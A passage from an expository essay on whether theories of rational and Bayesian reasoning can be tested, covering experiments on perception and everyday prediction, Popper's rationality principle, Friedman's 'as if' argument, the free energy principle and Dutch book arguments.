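If she answers 8, a psychologist can call her a perfect Bayesian by assuming that the variance of parcel weights equals the variance of her errors. If she answers 9.2, he can assume that the first variance is four times the second. Some pair of variances will fit any answer between 6 and 10, so if he chooses them after hearing her answer, he hasn't tested whether she is Bayesian. He can explain even an answer of 11 by saying that underestimates are bad for her back, so it is sensible to guess high. If he may also choose how bad each mistake is for her, he can explain any answer, just as an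 economist can explain any action if utility may depend on anything.

Asking about many parcels provides only a limited test of whether she is Bayesian. If she is, and the variances stay the same, a graph of her estimates against the weights she feels should be a straight line with slope V₁ / (V₁ + V₂), passing through the point where both are 6 kilos. A curved graph would count against this model. But any straight line through that point with a slope between 0 and 1 fits some choice of variances, including the line she would produce if she had just learnt to avoid extreme answers.

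The psychologist can test the hypothesis if he measures the variances separately. Suppose parcels have a variance of 4 in the depot's records and her errors have a variance of 1 in a test of her hands. If the hypothesis is true, she should answer 9.2, and an answer of 8 would count against it. If thick gloves raise the variance of her errors to 4, she should answer 8.

To test her hands, he can ask her many times which of two parcels is heavier. If he asked her for weights, her prior would already have affected her answers. When she compares two parcels, the prior pulls both impressions towards 6 kilos by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which one feels heavier. The number of wrong answers therefore shows how unreliable her hands are.

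### Teaching people a prior

In *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* (2004), Körding and Wolpert dealt with the prior by teaching it to people. Ten participants reached for a target with a finger they couldn't see. On each trial, a computer placed a cursor to the right of the finger, at a distance drawn at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 cm and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Halfway to the target, the computer either showed the cursor for a tenth of a second, as a single clear dot or a cloud of 25 dots with a small or large spread, or didn't show it at all. To land on the target, participants had to estimate the shift and correct for it.

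After 1,000 practice trials, participants who saw no cursor pointed 0.97 cm to the left of the target on average, close to the 1 cm that would be optimal based on the prior alone. When questioned afterwards, none reported noticing that the cursor had been shifted.

Körding and Wolpert compared three accounts of what people do when they see the cursor. If the true shift is 2 cm, someone who relies only on her eyes will correct by 2 cm on average, however blurred the cursor is. A Bayesian will correct by less than 2 cm, since shifts that large are rare, and by less still when the blur is worse. On the third account, people learn by trial and error how far to correct for each cursor position, without keeping track of how reliable the view was. They could learn this only from trials with a clear cursor, because only those trials ended by showing where the cursor had landed. They should therefore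 make the same correction at every level of blur.

People corrected less as the blur increased, which only the Bayesian account predicted. With a true shift of 2 cm, their average errors correspond to roughly 0.3 cm with the clear dot, 0.6 cm with the smaller cloud and 0.7 cm with the larger one. The account also implies that errors vanish when the shift equals the mean of the prior, and they did.

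Those three errors are a weaker test than they seem. Körding and Wolpert set the prior's variance, but they inferred how unreliable each participant's vision was from her errors. Their estimates were standard deviations of 0.36, 0.67 and 0.80 cm, and putting these into the Bayesian formula reproduces the errors they were inferred from. The stimulus alone would not have given those values. If the dots in each cloud fell independently around the cursor's position, an observer who averaged all 25 perfectly would have been uncertain by only 0.2 cm for the smaller cloud and 0.4 cm for the larger, apart from the uncertainty she already had with the clear dot. People may average dots badly, especially in a tenth of a second, but nobody measured this separately. Körding and Wolpert claim only a qualitative match, and say that a quantitative test of optimality would need a direct measure of sensory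 uncertainty.

In a second experiment, six new participants faced shifts that clustered around two values 4 cm apart. The Bayesian account predicts a curved relation between shift and error in this case, and the results showed one. Körding and Wolpert estimated the distance between the clusters from the errors and got 4.8 cm, give or take 0.8. This is good evidence that people had learnt about the two clusters, but weaker evidence against learning by trial and error, because this time participants saw where the cursor had landed at the end of every trial and could have learnt the curve directly.

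### Measuring the senses one at a time

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks had supplied the missing kind of measurement in 2002, in a task with two senses. Participants judged the size of a bar that they saw in a noisy three-dimensional display, felt between finger and thumb, or both. Ernst and Banks first measured how well each person could compare bars by sight alone and by touch alone. If the errors of the two senses are independent and people combine them ideally, the variance of the combined estimate follows from

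1 / V(both) = 1 / V(sight) + 1 / V(touch).

If each sense has a variance of 4, for example, the combined variance should be 2. The formula also implies how much a person should rely on each sense when the two disagree, and it implies that she should rely less on her eyes when the display gets noisier. These predictions were made without fitting any numbers to the judgements people made with both senses, and they matched those judgements closely.

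Dubois and colleagues compare this result with others in a survey of 23 papers. They score each on an index that is 1 if people combine two cues ideally and 0 if the second cue doesn't help. Ernst and Banks's participants scored 1. The average was 0.89 when the two cues seemed to belong to the same object, but only 0.37 when they seemed to belong to different ones. In one study, people judged the thickness of something like a sheet of glass that they could see and feel. They scored 0.84 when the two cues were in the same place and 0.17 when the cues were far enough apart. The hypothesis that people combine cues ideally therefore seems to hold only in a limited domain, as the ideal gas law does.

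However, researchers have to be able to identify that domain in advance. Most of the papers didn't report whether participants had perceived one object or two, so Dubois and colleagues guessed, and left out two studies they couldn't classify. A high score could easily make a guess of "one object" more likely. A new study could avoid this by asking participants how many objects they perceive before measuring how well they combine the cues.

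Experiments with two cues also need precise measurements. Someone with an index of 0.65 needs only about 27 per cent more energy than someone with a perfect score. A person who doesn't combine the cues, but has two separate chances to get the answer, would be expected to need a similar amount. With the 28 or so features of a four-letter word, the same index would mean needing about three times as much energy as someone with a perfect score, which is much easier to detect.

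### Priors from public records

Outside the laboratory, people already have priors about many everyday quantities. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) looked up data on these quantities instead of teaching them to participants. They asked two groups of undergraduates, one of 208 and one of 142, to make predictions such as how much a film will earn in total if it has taken $10 million so far, or how long a man of 39 will live. Each student answered one question on each of five topics, and the figure given in the question, such as the film's takings or the man's age, varied from student to student.

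The Bayesian prediction has two ingredients. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assume that we are equally likely to come across a film at any point in its earnings, so the probability of finding it at a given amount is 1/T if its eventual total is T. The prior comes from records of what films actually earn. Most earn modest sums and a few earn enormous ones, roughly according to a *power law*, on which the prior probability of a total T is proportional to T^(−γ) for some number γ. If a film has taken t so far, the probability that its total will exceed x is then (t/x)^γ. This equals one half when

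x = 2^(1/γ) × t,

and x is the model's prediction, since the total is equally likely to fall above or below it. With the γ that best fits films, the multiplier is about 1.5, so a film that has taken $40 million should end up with about $60 million.

Lifespans need a different rule, because they cluster around 75 years. The best prediction is about 75 for a man of 18 or 39, and slightly more than his current age for a man of 96. For terms in the US House of Representatives, the best rule is to add a fixed number of years to the time already served.

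| Quantity | Source of the prior | How the students' median answers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Lifespans, film lengths, film earnings, poem lengths, terms in the House | Public records | Indistinguishable from the predictions |
| Baking times of cakes | 619 entries on a recipe website | Close to the predictions |
| Reigns of pharaohs | 126 recorded reigns | Too high |
| Reigns of pharaohs, second attempt | Guesses by 35 other students | Close to the predictions |
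| Time on hold | The students' own answers | Fitted to the answers |

The first row is a serious test because Griffiths and Tenenbaum did not adjust any numbers to fit the answers, and a single rule could not have produced such different patterns. They compared their model with one that uses the same vague prior, proportional to 1/T, for everything. With that prior, the best prediction is always double the amount so far, so the model predicts that a man of 18 will die at 36 and a man of 83 will die at 166.

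The pharaohs are a less clear case. For a pharaoh who had already ruled for 11 years, the model predicts a total reign of about 17 or 18 years when its prior comes from historical records. The students' answers were generally higher than that, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other people how long a typical reign lasted. Their median answer was 30 years. With a prior based on that answer, the prediction rises to about 23 years, and the model matches the students' answers. The new prior came from different people and a different question, so it might not have improved the fit. But Griffiths and Tenenbaum looked for a new prior only after the first had failed, and they did not make the same check for the topics where the historical data had worked.

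The answers about time on hold don't test the model. No agreed data on hold times existed, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum tried priors of three shapes and kept the one that best fitted the answers. Here they openly assumed the model was correct and used it to infer what people believe. They also dropped a question about marriages because 52 per cent of the students said the marriage would last for ever.

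All these results concern the median of a group. In 2008 Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei showed that the same medians would appear if each student remembered only two films, or two cakes, and used a simple rule. No single student would then know the distribution, even though the group's median reflected it. They also found that this explanation accounted for the spread of the answers better than the ideal Bayesian reasoner did.

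Stephan Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Michael Kalish replied in 2009 with an experiment in which each person's answer determined the next question they were asked. Over a long series of questions, the answers of someone who knows the whole distribution should range across it, while the answers of someone who remembers two cases should settle on a few values. The answers were inconsistent with the theory that people remember only a few cases. Both sides were asking what each student knew, and they made progress by finding an experiment for which the two theories predicted different results.

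### The dispute over just-so stories

By 2011, psychologists were publishing Bayesian models of topics from vision to word learning, and critics suspected that many had been adjusted until they fitted the data. That year Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised what they called "Bayesian Fundamentalism", the practice of explaining behaviour as the best response to the environment without asking what goes on in the mind. They pointed out that Bayes's rule is simple, and that most of the content of a Bayesian model lies in its hypotheses and priors. In 2012 Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis compared such models to just-so stories. They argued that a modeller can choose the prior, the likelihoods and the costs of error after seeing the data, and that few modellers check whether a simpler, non-Bayesian rule would do as well.

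Bowers and Davis's charge holds for the parcel that feels like 10 kilos and for the time on hold. It is much weaker against Ernst and Banks, who measured the reliability of each sense in advance, and against the studies of lifespans and films. Körding and Wolpert fall in between, since they fitted the unreliability of vision but also derived a pattern inconsistent with two rival accounts. Jones and Love's complaint about mechanisms applies to more of these cases. Even a perfect match between students' predictions and film records doesn't show how a student arrives at her answer, which is why Mozer and his colleagues could offer a very different explanation of the same medians.

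Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater, Dennis Norris and Alexandre Pouget replied to Bowers and Davis that the Bayesian approach is a framework for building theories. They argued that no experiment can refute a framework by itself, and that psychologists should judge it by comparing its models with those of other frameworks. Differential equations are similar in that they can describe almost any motion, but a particular equation for a particular spring can be wrong.

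This seems right about frameworks, but it limits what successful models can show. If a failed model is never evidence against the claim that the mind is Bayesian, then a successful one isn't evidence for it either. Anyone making that claim has to count the failures too, because nine successes would be impressive in ten attempts but not in ninety, and journals are more likely to print the successes. Marcus and Davis (2013) raise this objection to the view that the mind performs near-optimal probabilistic inference, arguing that researchers tend to report tasks on which people do well and choose a different probabilistic model for each task without independent reasons. Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed the failures in perception in 2018 and found eight broad classes of them. They suggested that researchers stop asking whether people are optimal and instead build detailed models of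 what observers do.

The size-weight illusion shows how one Bayesian model can fail without refuting the Bayesian framework. When people lift a large box and a small one of equal weight, the small one feels heavier. Most people expect larger boxes to be heavier, so a Bayesian who combined that prior with the evidence of her hands should judge the large one heavier. Some researchers therefore called the illusion anti-Bayesian. In 2016 Megan Peters, Wei Ji Ma and Ladan Shams published a Bayesian model that produces the illusion because the lifter also infers each box's density and uses it to judge the box's weight.

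Bowers and Davis could fairly describe the new model as a story made up to fit a known result, since nobody would have proposed it if the illusion had gone the other way. But Peters and her colleagues also derived a new prediction from the model and confirmed that prediction in an experiment. As with Fresnel's theory of diffraction, the new prediction is better evidence for the model than the effect it was built to explain. The original model, with its simple prior about size, remains refuted.

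### Flexible predictors

In *The Myth of the Bayesian Brain* (2025), Madhur Mangalam criticises the hypothesis that the brain itself carries out or approximates Bayesian inference. He repeats the objection that it is flexible enough to accommodate almost any data. The hypothesis goes further than saying that people's answers resemble a Bayesian's, but not as far as the free energy principle, which extends a similar description to anything that persists. The experiments above could not establish it from people's answers alone, because different processes in the brain can produce the same answers.

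Researchers can now also compare theories with predictors that make almost no assumptions about how people reason. In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model they trained further on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly all of the experiments, it predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than existing psychological models did.

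If Centaur predicts people's answers better than a Bayesian model does, the Bayesian model must be missing some regularity in those answers. People could still be roughly Bayesian, since the missing regularity could be small. Centaur's success also wouldn't support any particular theory of how people reason, because the same training would presumably have taught it to imitate people who reasoned differently.

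Such a predictor is more useful for finding where a theory fails. Binz and his colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simpler theory did not, and used them to improve the theory. A flexible predictor might predict the postal worker's answers better than the Bayesian formula because they also depend on the weight of the previous parcel. A psychologist could then propose that she revises her prior after every delivery. To test this, he could write down how much her next estimate should rise after a long run of heavy parcels, and then give her those parcels.

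## Defences that protect a theory of rationality from contrary evidence

The psychologist who predicts the postal worker's next estimate accepts that her answer could prove him wrong. But when people don't act as a theory of rationality predicts, some of its defenders argue that something other than the theory is at fault, or that evidence of this kind could never refute it.

### Popper's rationality principle

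Popper told scientists not to rescue their theories from failed predictions, but he made an exception in the social sciences. *The Rationality Principle Idealized* (Miller 2012) describes Popper's example of Richard, a man trying to cross a road. To explain Richard's path, a social scientist lists the cars, the traffic signs and the rules of the road. She assumes that Richard wants to cross safely and knows something about his surroundings. She must also assume that he acts appropriately to this situation. Popper called this last assumption the *rationality principle*, and thought it sets the model in motion as Newton's laws do for a model of the solar system.

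Popper admitted that the rationality principle is false. A flustered driver, for example, may keep trying to park where there is plainly no room. But he advised social scientists to keep the principle when a prediction fails and change their description of the situation instead. If Richard steps in front of a car, they might suppose that he hadn't seen it.

Miller finds four reasons for this advice in Popper's work:

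- A model that includes the principle is more informative and easier to test.
- The principle is close enough to the truth that it is unlikely to be what made a model fail.
- Replacing it would make model-building arbitrary.
- Most rival models also contain it, so a test that compares them won't usually challenge it.

As Miller points out, none of these reasons guarantees that the principle will survive. It may still be at fault, even if that is unlikely, and a model without it could be closer to the truth.

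Popper's advice breaks his own rule only for the rationality principle, because the models built on it can still be falsified. Suppose a sociologist claims that pedestrians wait at a red light only because they fear a fine. If the town abolishes the fine and they still wait, her account of their situation was wrong. But if she follows Popper's advice, she can never conclude that they wait out of a habit that serves none of their aims.

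The advice is riskier if a theorist can describe the situation however she likes. Palacio-Vera and Ayala (2016), in *Popper's 'Rationality Principle' reconsidered*, distinguish two versions of the principle in Popper's work. In the first, people act appropriately to their situation as it really is. The example of the flustered driver, who tries to park where there is no room, shows that this is false. In the second, people act appropriately to the situation as they see it, and Popper applied this version even to a madman. Robert Nadeau considers the second version irrefutable. Maurice Lagueux thinks it is also false, because people sometimes act inappropriately even given how they see the situation. The driver may know that there is no room, but we need evidence about his beliefs and aims to show that.

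The philosopher Merrilee Salmon objects that, without such evidence, we can always say that a strange action seemed a good idea at the time. For example, a man who loses to his boss at chess may be trying to flatter him, much as the father at draughts may be losing on purpose. Miller concludes that social scientists sometimes have to ask people about their aims and compare the answers with other evidence. Popper had said that questionnaires about motives were not necessarily relevant, so he played down the evidence that would give his principle content.

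Miller argues that Popper's principle is best understood as an idealisation, like the assumption that the molecules of a gas don't attract one another. That assumption lets a chemist ignore the molecules' internal structure, even though this structure affects how strongly real molecules attract. Likewise, if we assume that people always take the best available action, we can ignore their moods and biases. On Miller's reading, people could often depart from the principle, as long as social scientists can correct for this systematically. Other scholars had read Popper as claiming that people act rationally most of the time.

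His main example of such a correction is prospect theory. Suppose we give someone $200 and offer her either another $100 or an even chance of another $200. We give someone else $400 and ask him either to return $100 or to accept an even chance of returning $200. Both are choosing between a certain $300 and an even chance of $200 or $400, but people tend to take the certain sum in the first case and gamble in the second. Prospect theory still assumes that people prefer more money to less. It adds that they judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before.

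If Miller is right, the principle needs no special protection. Economists can use it as a starting point and measure how large the corrections have to be, as chemists do with the ideal gas law. Miller also notes that the principle can't explain the corrections. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced these corrections because people depart from pure rationality, so pure rationality can't explain why people treat gains and losses differently. Popper had hoped that the principle could underlie all the social sciences, but the social sciences have to rely on psychology here.

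### Friedman's "as if"

Ayala and Palacio-Vera (2015) report in *Some Reflections on Popper's Approach to Rationality* that some critics accuse Popper of adopting the economist Milton Friedman's instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for prediction and need not be true. In a 1953 essay, Friedman argued that we can predict expert billiard players' shots well by supposing that they solve equations before each one. They don't, but they wouldn't be experts if their shots didn't roughly match the solutions. He argued that economists may likewise suppose that firms act *as if* they had calculated how to maximise their profits.

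The phrase "as if" can mean several things. In the mathematical theory of choice, utilities are only a way of representing preferences, so even a perfectly consistent chooser acts only "as if" she were maximising them. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski (2007) explain in *Unrealistic Assumptions in Rational Choice Theory* that this use of the phrase does not admit that anything is unrealistic. We can test whether someone chooses as if she were maximising utility by checking her choices for contradictions, as in the rice and beans example.

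Friedman's example of the expert billiards player suggests that a theory can describe people's behaviour correctly but be wrong about the thoughts behind it. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski call such a theory behaviourally realistic but psychologically unrealistic. We can test its claims about behaviour by measuring where the balls go, including under new conditions. Suppose we give the expert a heavier cue ball and tell him its weight. Someone who really solved the equations would adjust at once, but someone who relies on practice would probably miss for a while. If the expert misses, then he plays "as if" he solved the equations only under conditions like those in which he learnt to play.

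To support his claim about firms, Friedman argued that firms that don't maximise profits go out of business. This is plausible only where competition eliminates the less successful. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski suggest that this may be true of American churches, since they compete for members and depend on donations. A church may then supply what worshippers want even if its minister never thinks about the market. But Friedman gave no such argument for individuals, and shoppers who overpay aren't forced out of the market. Even among firms, competition favours those that make more profit than their rivals, and their profits may still be far below the maximum.

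Other economists argue that individual errors cancel out in a large group. This is true if people are as likely to guess too high as too low. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski point to overwhelming evidence that people have systematic biases, which need not cancel. If most borrowers underestimate the cost of a loan, their average estimate will also be too low.

On the most radical reading of "as if", false assumptions don't matter if the predictions are accurate. A theory used this way can still be tested, although Lehtinen and Kuorikoski call the view "mere window dressing" when nobody tests the predictions. But even accurate predictions may not be evidence that people maximise anything.

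Gary Becker showed in 1962 that shoppers who choose at random would still, on average, buy less of a good when its price rises. Suppose each has £10 for rice and beans and spends a random share of it on rice, with every share equally likely. On average they spend £5 on rice, which buys 5 kilos at £1 a kilo but only 2.5 kilos at £2. Shoppers who maximise the quantity of rice multiplied by the quantity of beans also spend £5 each on rice. In a large group, total sales are therefore almost the same under both theories at any price, so a fall in sales when the price rises favours neither. Individual purchases could distinguish the theories, because only the maximisers would all buy the same amount of rice.

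In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder published a similar result for a simulated market, in which computer programs made random bids and offers. As long as the programs couldn't trade at a loss, they achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski conclude that the limits on what traders could spend explain this result, rather than any assumption about how traders behave. An economist who wants to predict only such totals can safely assume that people maximise, but her success isn't evidence that they do.

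### Whether having beliefs requires rationality

Another defence starts from an idea that Lagueux also discusses, that we can understand an action only if the person had reasons for it. The philosopher Donald Davidson developed an argument of this kind from the 1970s. If a stranger says that it is raining, puts up an umbrella and wipes her shoes when she comes in, we can conclude that she believes it is raining. If she says the same words but waters the garden and complains about the drought, we begin to doubt that we have understood her. Davidson concluded that a creature whose supposed beliefs mostly conflicted would have no beliefs at all. This may seem to imply that no experiment could show people to be irrational.

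L. Jonathan Cohen reached a similar conclusion in 1981 with a different argument. He argued that we can justify rules of reasoning only by appealing to judgements that people find compelling on reflection. The same judgements also reveal people's underlying ability to reason, so the ability and the rules have to agree. Experiments may show that people make slips or lack training, but on Cohen's view they can't show that the ability itself is faulty, just as slips of the tongue don't show that English speakers don't know English.

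Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had already objected to this view in 1980, arguing that people may accept bad rules even on reflection. Some gamblers go on believing that a run of reds at roulette makes black more likely. By Cohen's standard, their rule would seem to be good. Cohen could reply that they haven't reflected enough. But unless he says in advance how much reflection is enough, he can give the same reply to any result.

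Stich also answered the argument about interpretation by saying that to understand other people, we need them to be similar to us rather than ideally rational, and we make plenty of mistakes ourselves. In an experiment published in 1983, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda who had been deeply concerned with social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 per cent chose it.

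We can easily say what these students believed about Linda. A defender of their rationality can suggest that they took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. That may be true of some of them, but a psychologist can find out by asking them or by rewording the question. The general point that believers must be mostly rational doesn't settle how these students read the phrase.

No human could be perfectly consistent. Suppose someone's beliefs concern 100 simple statements, each true or false. To be sure that her beliefs don't conflict, she would have to check 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, combinations. A computer that checked a trillion combinations a second would need about 40 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe. There are better methods for many cases, but no known method is fast in all of them. Christopher Cherniak used a similar calculation to argue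 that having beliefs requires only minimal rationality. If he is right, no observation of a believer could refute the claim that believers are minimally rational, but the students' answers about Linda still count against the claim that people reason perfectly.

### The free energy principle

Defenders of the *free energy principle*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston introduced, readily concede that observation can't refute it. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) summarises the principle as the claim that the brain seeks to minimise surprise. Here the *surprise* of an observation o is −ln P(o), so the less probable an observation is, the more surprising it is. Calculating P(o) can be very hard because it involves every possible cause of the observation. The theory therefore uses a quantity that is easier to calculate and never smaller than the surprise.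 If Q gives someone's degrees of belief about the possible causes θ, her *variational free energy* is

F = the average of ln Q(θ) − ln P(o, θ), weighted by Q,

where P(o, θ) is the probability that the cause and the observation occur together. F equals the surprise plus a penalty for how far Q is from the answer that Bayes's rule gives.

For example, suppose someone wakes up and sees a wet street. She had thought rain and a dry night equally likely, and that the street would be wet with a probability of 0.8 after rain and 0.2 otherwise. The probability of a wet street was therefore 0.5, and its surprise is about 0.69. If she still gives rain a probability of 0.5, F is about 0.92. If she raises it to 0.8, as Bayes's rule requires, F falls to about 0.69, its lowest possible value.

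*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls the principle almost tautological and compares it to Hamilton's principle of least action in physics. It accepts that observations may refute an application of the principle to particular phenomena, but not the mathematics. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) similarly describes the principle as a formal structure with no specific empirical content.

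*The math is not the territory* (Andrews, 2021) defends this position by separating a model's mathematical structure from its *construal*, which is what a scientist takes the mathematics to represent. In 1910 Alfred Lotka proposed a set of equations for chemical reactions. In 1926 Vito Volterra used equivalent equations to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic had flourished when the First World War nearly stopped fishing there. Catch records could show that Volterra was wrong about the fish, but not that the equations were wrong. Andrews concludes that it is a category error to demand that the free energy principle itself be falsifiable.

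This is close to Giere's distinction between a model and a theoretical hypothesis, and it seems right. But then successful models can't support the principle either, and the same is true of the claim that the mind is Bayesian. The statement that brains minimise free energy is a separate hypothesis that needs its own evidence. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) agrees that the principle is untestable but objects to the comparison with least action. Physicists who use the principle of least action also claim that it describes real systems well, a claim that could have turned out to be false. According to *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, it is hard to say what the free energy principle predicts, because different applications assume different models, approximations and mechanisms in the brain.

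Critics also accuse users of the principle of mistaking features of their mathematics for features of the world. In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022, revised 2025), Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston reply that this charge is itself a fallacy. Even if they are right, only an experiment can show whether a particular model built on the principle fits a particular brain.

### The experiment on cultured neurons

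In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) set out to test such a model on living cells. They grew brain cells from rat embryos in a dish with 64 electrodes and stimulated them with 32 electrical inputs. These inputs depended on two hidden sources that switched on and off at random. Half of the inputs copied the first source 75 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent, and the other half did the reverse. With training, the neurons came to respond selectively to one source or the other, although they received only mixtures of the two.

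Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, asked whether responses like these were consistent with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. In the 2023 study, Isomura and colleagues tried to predict the responses. They fitted a simple mathematical network to the cells' responses at the beginning of training and used it to infer which prior and which model of the inputs the cells were implicitly using. From these they worked out how the connections between cells should change if the cells reduced free energy. They report that this correctly predicted both the changes in the connections and the responses after training. Drugs that made the cells more or less excitable also disrupted their performance, in a way consistent with a change in the prior.

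These predictions could have failed, so the study tested something. But the mathematical network learns by reducing a quantity that Isomura and colleagues call its cost, and earlier work had proved that the cost of any network of this class is equivalent to free energy under some model. A researcher could therefore have derived the same predictions from the cost without knowing about free energy. The success of the predictions supports this account of how the cells learn over accounts that predict something else, but it doesn't support calling the cells Bayesian rather than just saying that they reduce a cost.

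A later review, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, calls the study the most direct evidence yet that such cells perform Bayesian inference. The evidence would be more direct if researchers could also compare the cells with a network whose learning has no Bayesian description.

### When it is reasonable to blame something else

Physicists also protect successful theories from contrary evidence. When Uranus strayed from the path calculated from Newton's theory, astronomers suggested that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Ostapiuk (2024) points out in *Neoclassical Economics' Immunisation Strategies Against Behavioural Economics* that Popper accepted this repair because astronomers could test it independently by looking for the planet. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of the position that Urbain Le Verrier had predicted. Le Verrier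 later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain the irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but there was no such planet, and Einstein's theory of gravitation eventually explained the orbit.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists may protect the core of a theory for a long time. He judged their repairs by whether they predicted new facts and whether some of those predictions came true. Both unseen planets led to new predictions, but only Neptune's came true. Lakatos called a research programme *degenerating* if scientists only ever adjusted its theory to fit the latest failure. Ostapiuk describes how mainstream economists have answered behavioural economics by saying that people always maximise some kind of utility, within the limits of their time, information and mental abilities. Without a separate account of those limits, this reply predicts nothing new.

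When a prediction fails, Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, considers how sure scientists already were of each assumption behind it. To predict next year's sugar price, an economist must assume that most buyers prefer to pay less and that no drought, new tax or health scare will interfere. If the prediction fails, the economist can reasonably suspect interference first. This excuse is much weaker in an experiment that controls for such disturbances. It is also less convincing if economists need it often and a rival theory does not need it.

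Both criteria apply when someone blames an error in reasoning on limited memory. Suppose a psychologist has two urns. In one, 70 per cent of the balls are red and the rest are blue, and in the other the proportions are reversed. He chooses an urn by tossing a coin and draws 12 balls from it, returning each before the next draw. A volunteer sees eight red balls and four blue ones, but only two of the last five are red. Each red ball multiplies the odds that the urn is mostly red by 7/3, and each blue ball divides them by the same amount. The final odds are therefore (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97 per cent, but the volunteer answers 30 per cent.

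The psychologist says that she is a perfect Bayesian but remembered only the last five balls. Those were two reds and three blues, which do give 30 per cent. But if he hasn't measured her memory, he can wait for her answer and then choose which balls to say she forgot. If she remembered only the four blue balls, she should say 3 per cent, and if she remembered only the eight red ones, 99.9 per cent. Eleven other answers are possible in between, so he could explain almost anything she said.

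Suppose he had tested her memory first and found that she could recall only the last five colours in a long series. He would then have to predict 30 per cent before she answered. He could also make predictions for new conditions.

| Condition | If she remembers every ball | If she remembers only the last five |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 97% | 30% |
| Same 12 balls, but four of the last five are red | 97% | 93% |
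| Original order, with a written list of the draws | 97% | 97% |

If these predictions come true, the repair meets Lakatos's standard, because without it nobody would expect her answer to jump from 30 to 93 per cent when the same balls appear in a different order. If she still answers 30 per cent with the list in front of her, poor memory does not explain her answer.

A numerical example illustrates Hausman's point. Suppose her colleague initially thinks the probability is 80 per cent that she reasons perfectly from whatever she remembers, and 30 per cent that she remembers all 12 balls. He treats the two claims as independent and expects an answer of 97 per cent only if both are true. If he learns only that she gave some other answer, he should lower the first probability to 74 per cent and the second to 8 per cent. If she had the written list, he might be 99 per cent sure that she had all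 the information. A wrong answer should then lower his probability that she reasons perfectly from 80 to about 4 per cent.

It can therefore be reasonable to suspect the volunteer's memory before anyone has measured it, but that suspicion is not evidence that she reasons perfectly. Even if all the predictions in the table come true, they support only the claim that she reasons well from the balls she remembers. The stronger claim, that she makes the best use of everything she has seen, is false.

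## Ideal minds as standards for how to reason

The volunteer's answer of 30 per cent isn't evidence against the figure of 97 per cent, which follows from the contents of the urns and the balls drawn. A *descriptive* theory describes how people reason or choose, and a *normative* theory sets out how they should. If a waiter adds £18 and £27 and gets £35, the customer corrects the bill, not the rules of arithmetic, and she would do the same even if every waiter in town made that mistake.

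The third premise of the numbered argument, that a mismatch with real minds doesn't count against the theory, is therefore right about norms. But a match can't support them either, as with the free energy principle. If an economist calls expected utility theory a norm whenever people violate it, they can't also cite the people who comply as evidence for it.

Counting also supports arithmetic, since a customer who counts out 18 coins and 27 coins will find that she has 45. No count can show whether a guaranteed fortune is better than a gamble on a larger one, so objections to a norm of choice must have some other basis.

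### Inconsistent rules and sure losses

One objection to a set of norms is that it is inconsistent. Suppose we should believe any claim with a probability above 99 per cent, and should never hold beliefs that can't all be true. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9 per cent chance of losing. We should then believe of every ticket that it will lose, and also believe that one will win. Henry Kyburg, who published this example in 1961, kept the rule about high probabilities and allowed beliefs that can't all be true. Other philosophers do the opposite. The objection rules out keeping both rules but, like Foucault's measurement of light, it doesn't show which one to give up. Many silly rules, such as "Always bet on the horse with the longest name", also pass the test of consistency.

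Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed a stronger objection in the 1920s and 1930s. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60 per cent confident that it won't. She considers £6 a fair price for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains, and also for one that pays £10 if it stays dry. If a bookmaker sells her both at that price, she pays £12 and gets back £10 whatever the weather.

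| Tomorrow | Rain ticket | Dry ticket | Price of both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | £10 | £0 | £12 | £2 loss |
| Dry | £0 | £10 | £12 | £2 loss |

If she were 40 per cent confident of each, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for £8 and collect £10. If someone's probabilities obey the standard rules, no finite set of bets she considers fair can guarantee her a loss. A norm that permitted 60 per cent confidence in each would permit people to pay £12 for a certain £10.

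This is a weak warning about money, because she can refuse to bet. Ramsey saw the loss as a symptom of inconsistency, since she values £10 differently depending on whether it comes as a banknote or as two tickets. The inconsistency is a more serious fault, although the argument assumes that two bets together are worth the sum of their separate values.

In 1998 the philosopher James M. Joyce offered an argument that doesn't rely on bets. Each forecast gets a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't. Whatever the weather, our forecaster's total penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If she had said 50 and 50, it would have been 0.50, so she can know today that 50 and 50 is closer to the truth. This result depends on the choice of penalty. With plain differences instead of squares, both forecasts score 1,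 so anyone defending the argument has to explain why squares are the better measure.

### Savage's change of mind

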